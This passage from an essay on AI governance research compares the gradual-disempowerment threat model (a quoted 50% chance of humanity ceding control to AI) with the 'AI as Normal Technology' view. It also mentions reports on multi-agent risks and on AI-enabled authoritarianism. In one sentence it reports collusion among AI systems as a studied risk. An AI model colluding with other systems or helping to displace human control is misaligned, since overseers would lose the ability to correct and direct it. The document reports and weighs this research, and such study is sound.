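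*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* answers some common ways of dismissing the problem. Some researchers accept that human labour may lose its economic value but avoid the implications for the state, and others leave the whole matter to future aligned AI. These descriptions are fair, but they do not show that the researchers are wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* establishes that incentives could favour a bad outcome, but it is much less informative about how likely that outcome is. Its only striking number is a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, which Kulveit and colleagues quote as the stated belief of the researcher Andrew Critch.

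### A slower view of AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued against licensing in 2023, also emphasised the neglected harms, but started from opposite assumptions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. If they are right, inequality, job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power and the decline of democracy deserve more attention than sudden catastrophe. They wanted governments to make society more resilient, and thought attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power further.

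Narayanan and Kapoor therefore list many of the same harms as Kulveit and colleagues but expect people to stay in control and have time to adapt. The disagreement is about how quickly organisations will let AI make important decisions. Most of the officials in GovAI's 2026 survey use AI daily, which shows that routine adoption can be fast. But it is weak evidence of how quickly organisations will hand over decisions, because an official who uses AI to draft a letter has not given up any authority.

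Either view leaves a role for rules on models. Even in a slow transition, some people would want to make pathogens, and flaws in widely used models could spread through the economy. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the transition will be slow, the proposals left out most of what matters. The omissions are easier to excuse if AI becomes dangerous very soon.

### Structural research elsewhere

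GovAI's narrower focus matters less because some other organisations have taken up the older questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which grew out of the paper that Garfinkel highlighted in 2021, supports research on how AI systems and people can work together. It published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which covers coordination failures, conflict and collusion among AI systems. Testing each system alone would not reveal these dangers. GovAI staff contributed to the report, so the two organisations' work is not entirely separate.

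The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Robert Trager co-directs, has worked on the threat of totalitarianism. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* is about systems already in use, such as citywide face recognition and software that removes social media posts as they appear. It calls for more research on technical safeguards, including ways to analyse data while protecting privacy, and finds little evidence about how often anyone deploys these safeguards. The paper covers systems that a frontier model rule would miss, but a government intent on repression would have no reason to install the safeguards.

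*Gradual Disempowerment* came mostly from universities and small research groups in Prague, Montreal and Toronto. It mainly called for basic research, on the grounds that nobody yet knew how to keep whole societies responsive to human interests once people were no longer essential to them. Officials were asking GovAI for a very different kind of advice in 2023. A minister could adopt a testing requirement within a year or two, but there was no equally developed proposal for preserving citizens' influence over a state that no longer needed their work.
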